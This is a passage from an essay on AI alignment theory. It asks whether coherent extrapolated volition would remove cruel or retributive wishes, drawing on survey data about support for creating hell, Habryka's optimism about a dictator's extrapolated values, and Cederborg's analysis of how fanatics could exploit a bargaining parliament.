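| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
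|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

The strict measure gives much lower figures. In Pakistan, 51% of participants agreed with creating hell, 25% agreed and also chose "forever", and only 10.5% met all three conditions. The Pakistani sample was the least reliable, because just 13% of participants there passed the initial checks.

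Althaus and his co-authors warn that answers to abstract hypothetical questions are unreliable, that online participants do not represent whole countries, and that translation may have changed some meanings. Some participants may have rushed and treated the question about hell as a chance to condemn evil people. When stricter checks reduced the sample to 748 participants, the results were similar but somewhat less punitive. The survey is therefore better evidence that this attitude exists in all six countries than of how many people would act on it. The essay adds that acting on it could become much easier if a powerful AI asked people what they wanted and then carried it out.

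Agreement with creating hell correlated with sadism (rank correlation 0.25). The sadism questionnaire did not ask about what people deserve, so shared wording on that subject does not explain the link. Squared, the correlation implies that sadism accounts for only about 6% of the variation in how people ranked on agreement with creating hell. Careless answers may have weakened the correlation, but sadism still seems to explain only a small part of the support for hell. That support correlated slightly more strongly (0.26 to 0.37) with agreement with several fanatical statements, such as that some sources of knowledge are always correct and beyond doubt.

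### Why a sense of justice may do more harm than sadism

A sadist usually has to hide his motive, but someone who believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer can argue for it openly, write it into law and recruit others. The retributivist may also be prouder of wanting others to suffer than the sadist is. *What is malevolence?* cites research in which even people with relatively high levels of dark traits tended to rate those traits as unlikeable. This difference in how people regard their own wishes could affect whether those wishes withstand reflection.

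People who want others to suffer as a matter of justice can also want far more victims than a sadist does. A sadist might be satisfied with a few, while someone who thinks that 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain has more than 80 million people in mind today. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that most malevolent people could be bought off more easily because their desires are self-centred and opportunistic. To someone who thinks the victims deserve their pain, accepting payment to spare them might feel like a betrayal.

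Abundance may not solve this problem. In a comment on the essay, Althaus argues that once goods are plentiful and people no longer need jobs, more of their disagreements may be about what they value for its own sake. A richer society could satisfy a thief's wants without hurting anyone, but not the wants of someone who wishes the wicked to suffer.

Ordinary retributivism is much milder than this. Most people want to punish only a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers, and they don't want the suffering to be extreme or endless. Religious belief in hell also doesn't commit anyone to building one. According to the essay, no serious theologian is known to have proposed it, and most believers would probably regard the idea as blasphemy.

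Fanaticism could remove these limits by leading people to see everyone who disagrees as evil and no punishment as too severe. According to the essay, the leaders of fanatical movements almost always have highly elevated dark traits, and their followers often fail to notice. A sadistic leader can then rely on sincere believers who take no pleasure in cruelty but think his victims deserve it.

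## Would cruelty survive reflection?

A sadistic leader and the sincere believers who follow him may both want their victims to suffer. Extrapolation would preserve this wish only if they still approved of it after thinking it through, which philosophers call reflective endorsement. A man who hits someone in anger and regrets it the next morning does not endorse his cruelty, so extrapolation should remove it. The hard cases are people who would not regret their cruelty even after thinking it through.

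### A Caligula who makes no mistakes

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an "ideally coherent Caligula" who aims only to make others suffer. He has his facts right, reasons perfectly and has no conflicting desires. The philosopher Sharon Street later used such characters to defend the view that a person's reasons depend on what that person values. On her view, this Caligula has reason to torture people. His victims have every reason to stop him, but cannot show him that he contradicts himself. Street also stresses that such a being would be very unlike any human we know.

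Extrapolation would do little to him. He already knows the facts, and the person he wishes to be is the person he is.

A moral realist, who believes in moral truths that do not depend on what anyone values, would answer that Caligula does make a mistake, because he misses that his victims' agony is a reason to stop whether or not he cares about it. An AI that taught him everything would teach him this too, but that would only help if it changed what he wants. Some realists think that nobody can fully grasp a moral truth without being moved by it. Others think a man can know that torture is wrong and go on enjoying it, in which case a fully informed Caligula stays cruel.

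Yudkowsky's own theory does not guarantee that reflection would remove cruelty. On Arbital, he equates what a person means by "right" with what that person would want after extrapolation, and he doubts that all humans are asking the same moral question. Under this theory, an AI that correctly followed Caligula's CEV would torture people.

The Caligula example shows only that coherent cruelty is possible. Real people have mixed desires, and extrapolation could favor some of them over others. Suppose a manager enjoys humiliating his staff but is also ashamed of it. Yudkowsky includes greater self-control in extrapolation, but he notes that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. With more self-control, the manager might get rid of his cruelty because he is ashamed of it, or get rid of his shame because part of him despises it.

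### Why cruel people might resist change

Althaus argues in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* that some people would keep their cruel urges after reflection. He thinks some people with strong dark personality traits dislike their urges and would change if they could, while others approve of their urges and see empathy as weakness. He asks how many would want to change but gives no figure.

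People with fairly high levels of dark traits tend to rate those traits as unlikeable, which is mildly encouraging. But disliking a trait is different from wanting to lose it, and people can want to lose it for selfish reasons. A man might want to control his temper because he has lost two jobs over it. If he had unlimited power, he would no longer have that reason. A wish to change for his victims' sake would be much better evidence of what he would want after extrapolation.

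Althaus expects fanatics' beliefs to resist even a long reflection, because their ideologies forbid questioning. A fanatic might hear every argument and keep his view, or he might refuse to listen. If he refuses, we learn little about what he would have concluded, but CEV is supposed to work that out without his cooperation. His refusal matters much more for a long reflection or an intent-aligned AI, since neither works out what he would conclude if he listened.

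CEV may not avoid the problem entirely, though. In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky says the AI should extrapolate people's wishes the way they want them extrapolated. A fanatic might want an extrapolation that never exposes him to heresy, and a designer would have to decide whether to respect that wish.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives the hypothetical example of a theocratic leader in 2040 who controls a powerful AI and believes that unbelievers deserve endless pain. The AI could tell him whether his scripture is true, but he thinks asking would be a sin, so he asks it for better sermons instead. Later he worries that his faith or his successors' might weaken, so he orders the AI to make it unshakable. His decisions all follow from what he already believes, and they lead to value lock-in, the fixing of values so firmly that later reflection cannot change them.

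Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, expects some people to use AI this way. In an interview that Althaus quotes, he describes someone who builds an AI to promote his religion and does not want it to question or improve that religion.

Suppose that the leader does ask, and learns that his god does not exist. If he wanted unbelievers to suffer only because God commanded it, he no longer has a reason to want it. But Thane Ruthenis, commenting on *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, suggests that hell may by then have become part of the leader's idea of a just world, which he values for its own sake. Another commenter points out that a man with such an AI has in effect become a god. If the leader believes that a god may send people to hell, he can still believe this and send them there himself.

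Thinking for a long time does not reliably remove the wish to punish. Thomas Aquinas, whom Althaus quotes, was among the most careful thinkers of the Middle Ages, yet he wrote that "the blessed will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked". He meant that they would rejoice in God's justice, which is retributivism rather than sadism. Aquinas also reasoned from religious premises that better information might have changed, so his example does not show what he would have wanted if he had known everything an advanced AI could teach him.

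The order in which someone learns and changes could matter too. Suppose the leader blames heretics for a famine. His hatred may fade if he first learns that a crop disease caused the famine. But if he first gains the power to edit his own mind, he may make the hatred permanent, and learning the cause later will make no difference. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper calls it "spread" when extrapolation could end in several places. When an AI extrapolates only one person, a designer has to decide how to handle spread, and that choice could determine whether the result is cruel.

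But a man who hates heretics only because he blames them for a famine should want to know what really caused it, since he wants to prevent the next one. He has no reason to protect his hatred from the answer. Lock-in is therefore a greater danger when someone has come to value the hatred itself.

### Habryka's case for optimism

Habryka gives the fullest argument on the other side in his April 2026 essay. He doesn't assume moral realism, and he accepts that people's values might diverge widely as they reflect. He claims that even a bad ruler's CEV would probably produce a good future, and certainly a better one than an empty universe or a future based on the extrapolated values of a randomly chosen non-human mammal.

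Habryka's main reason is that most cruelty by rulers is a means of staying in power. A dictator who depends on a small group of supporters has to pay them off and crush his rivals, whether he wants to or not. If an AI made him secure, he could stop. Habryka guesses that Putin enjoys being admired, which doesn't require his admirers to suffer. He also guesses that Putin has friends he wishes well and shares most people's sense of beauty.

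In the comments, Habryka makes a similar point about hatred. Because hatred is mostly instinctive, he expects it to change a great deal once a person has plenty of everything, has thought for longer and is no longer in the middle of a conflict.

History gives this view limited support. Kaj Sotala, who wrote the 2017 paper on superintelligence and suffering with Gloor, observes in a reply to Habryka that Stalin and the Kim dynasty in North Korea became more brutal as the checks on their power disappeared. If their cruelty had been only a means of gaining control, it should have declined once they had it. However, even Stalin at the height of his power could fear a plot or an invasion. No ruler has had the complete security that Habryka imagines, so these cases cannot show how a ruler would behave with it.

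Habryka then considers a ruler who wants revenge even when he is safe. The ruler might torture a thousand enemies on Earth forever and still let good lives fill the rest of the universe. The harm would outweigh the good only if he created new victims, for instance by making trillions of copies of one enemy. Habryka thinks few people would want this, because it would take either unusual views about whether hurting a copy hurts the original or a fanatical devotion that Habryka considers incompatible with holding power.

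The claim about fanatics and power is the weakest part of Habryka's argument. Hitler governed Germany for twelve years while devoted to a murderous ideology. Habryka may be right that powerful people need minds that work well, but a person can be good at politics and still organize everything around a hatred.

### Hatred that protects itself

Sotala doubts that someone consumed by hatred would stop to consider what a copy is. In his reply to Habryka, he describes a man who hates Bob so much that no amount of Bob's pain is enough. Once Bob is suffering as much as he can, the only way to hurt him more is to make another Bob. Each copy relieves the man only briefly before he needs another.

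Habryka answers that this hatred looks like a compulsion, and that people do not usually endorse their compulsions. Sotala agrees that some haters would be glad to lose their hatred, but argues that others would realize Bob would suffer less if they stopped hating him. Because they want him to suffer, they would reflect only in ways that preserved their hatred.

A smoker wants a cigarette now, but he usually doesn't want to still crave cigarettes in ten years, so he can welcome a cure. But if a man wants Bob to suffer forever, curing him of that desire would frustrate it, because the desire is about the future. The same reasoning applies to good desires. A mother would refuse a pill that made her stop loving her children, partly because of what would then happen to them.

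### Would a sadist need real victims?

Another commenter on Habryka's essay suggests that sadists mainly want a feeling. If so, an AI could give them that feeling, or a stronger one, without any victims. To test this, the commenter asks whether the person would still want the thing if it stopped feeling good. People stop watching a film when they no longer enjoy it, but parents go on looking after their children through miserable nights. The commenter thinks that enjoying power over others is more like watching a film, but is not sure enough to risk the world on it.

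If this is right, sadism may be easier to satisfy harmlessly than retributivism. A sadist might be content with convincing puppets that feel nothing. Someone who believes that justice requires murderers to suffer would not accept the puppets, because the real murderers would go unpunished. But some sadists may also care whether their victims really suffer. Another commenter objects that few people would choose to have their pleasures disconnected from reality.

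A sadist who does insist on real victims might also want a great many of them. One reply to Habryka argues that people who enjoy torture would find beauty and richness in its many forms, and would explore them as others explore art. Art lovers generally want new paintings as well as existing ones. Habryka's point about revenge doesn't help here, because a taste for cruelty isn't limited to particular targets as revenge is. He concedes that such a person would be a much harder case, but he thinks the trait is extremely rare even among dictators and puts the chance that Putin has it at about 3%.

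Whether 3% is reassuring depends on how bad the cruel future would be. Suppose a good future is worth +1, an empty universe is worth 0 and a cruel future is worth −*k*. With a 97% chance of the good future and a 3% chance of the cruel one, the gamble beats an empty universe only if *k* is less than about 32. Elsewhere, Habryka says he is more than 90% confident that Putin's CEV would turn out well. At exactly 90%, with a 10% chance of the cruel future, the limit on *k* falls to 9.

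Some people would put *k* far higher. One commenter would rather have no future than a new paradise in which one person is tortured for as long as physics allows. The commenter is less strict when the paradise is for people who already exist, and would accept the risk if humanity chose it without anyone knowing who the victim would be. Habryka thinks some large number of happy lives must outweigh one person's torture, and that the only question is how large. The two could agree completely about Putin's psychology and still disagree about whether to let him shape the future.

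Ruthenis argues that a very selfish ruler might not fill the universe with happy people. Such a ruler might instead save its resources to prolong his own life and keep a small court whose members live or die at his whim, in which case nearly everyone who exists would live in terror. Habryka replies that most people want children who will have children of their own, and that this alone would eventually fill the universe.

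### Rulers who never reflect

A ruler's CEV matters only if somebody carries it out. Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter on Habryka's essay, thinks Putin would very probably not reconsider anything important, even with a superintelligent AI at his command. People dislike changing their minds and may ignore an AI whose advice implies they are bad.

Habryka finds it hard to imagine Putin staying the same over long periods. Putin understands the value of intelligence and information and presumably does not want to die, so he would have centuries to make himself wiser, as slowly as he liked. He would have to make an effort to stay the same for that long.

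However, a ruler can become more intelligent without examining his values. He might improve his memory, master physics and learn to predict his rivals, and never ask whether they deserve what he does to them. As one commenter points out, locking in his present values would even be rational by those values. Habryka accepts that in most of the ways Putin could gain such power, events would go much less sensibly than in Habryka's essay, which assumes a capable AI that is loyal to its user's deeper interests. Habryka's argument is therefore about CEV, and gives little reassurance about an intent-aligned AI controlled by a cruel man.

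### How cruelty can buy influence in a group

Extrapolating everyone together should dilute the wishes of a cruel minority, but some ways of combining wishes strengthen them instead. One is the bargaining parliament whose random draw Yudkowsky rejected in 2023. Bostrom devised it in *Moral uncertainty* (2009) for a person torn between moral theories. The delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, unaware that the option with the most votes always wins.

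In the version for CEV, each delegate represents a person. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) shows what a few fanatics could do with these rules. Suppose one of ten delegates wants to torture the other nine, who each value being tortured at −1,000 and every other outcome on offer at 0. Without a deal, the torturer votes for torture, and the others believe this has a one in ten chance of happening. Each of the nine then has an expected value of −100, so each would accept any certain loss smaller than 100 to prevent that vote.

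The lottery the nine fear never takes place. If they voted together for a harmless option, it would win nine to one. They give in because the rules require them to bargain as if the danger were real.

The torturer must also want a deal. If he values suffering in proportion to its amount, a one-in-ten chance of 1,000 units is worth as much to him as 100 units for certain. He would then demand at least 100, and no bargain would leave both sides better off. Cederborg avoids this by assuming that the fanatics would trade a small chance of the worst punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. If the torturer would settle for 60 units for certain, everyone would prefer any amount between 60 and 100 to the lottery.

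Delegates with worse wishes have more influence. If the torturer wanted something that the others valued at −1,000,000, they would accept a guaranteed loss of up to 100,000 to avoid that risk. A delegate who only wants to be left alone has nothing comparable to bargain with. Cederborg points out that the lesser punishment can be arbitrarily terrible, provided the AI can think of something far worse. In his example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each non-fanatic, makes that person care deeply about them, and torments the minds for 10¹⁵ years.

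Other voting rules have their own dangers. Cederborg notes that if the delegates knew that the largest bloc always wins, any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else. For example, six of the ten delegates could vote to torture the other four. If every delegate had a veto, a single delegate who could not tolerate leaving heretics unpunished could block every humane plan.

### Whose wishes should count, and which?

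A designer could leave the torturer out, but someone would have to identify him, and tests for dark traits are unreliable. Excluding people would also restart the fight over the AI, which Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. Habryka is optimistic about individual rulers but still wants broad representation in any CEV, partly because it would discourage arms races.

Cederborg proposes to restrict wishes instead of people. Under his rule, the AI ignores any wish about a person unless the wish shows concern for her well-being or she would approve of the AI considering it. The torturer keeps his vote on everything else, but his wish to hurt the other nine no longer counts, so he cannot demand concessions from them in exchange for giving it up.

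The rule would also exclude much milder wishes. A widow's wish that her husband's killer suffer in prison would not count unless the killer agreed. Her wish that he never hurt anyone else might still count, because it shows concern for his possible victims. Many people would think that fair, but retributivists would say that the rule decides a moral question against their view before any reflection begins.

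The meaning of "concern" could also cause trouble. An inquisitor may sincerely believe he burns heretics to save their souls. Extrapolation should correct him if he is wrong about souls, so the rule works best when the AI applies it to extrapolated wishes rather than present ones.

A larger gap concerns victims who do not exist yet. Cederborg's rule protects each person whose values the AI extrapolates. It would stop a sadist from torturing his neighbours, and probably from creating minds in order to distress those neighbours. It would not clearly stop him from creating strangers and torturing them without anyone else ever knowing, since that wish is not about anyone the rule protects. A designer could close the gap by extending the same protection to every mind that can suffer, as Moret's proposal would, but would then have to decide which minds can suffer.
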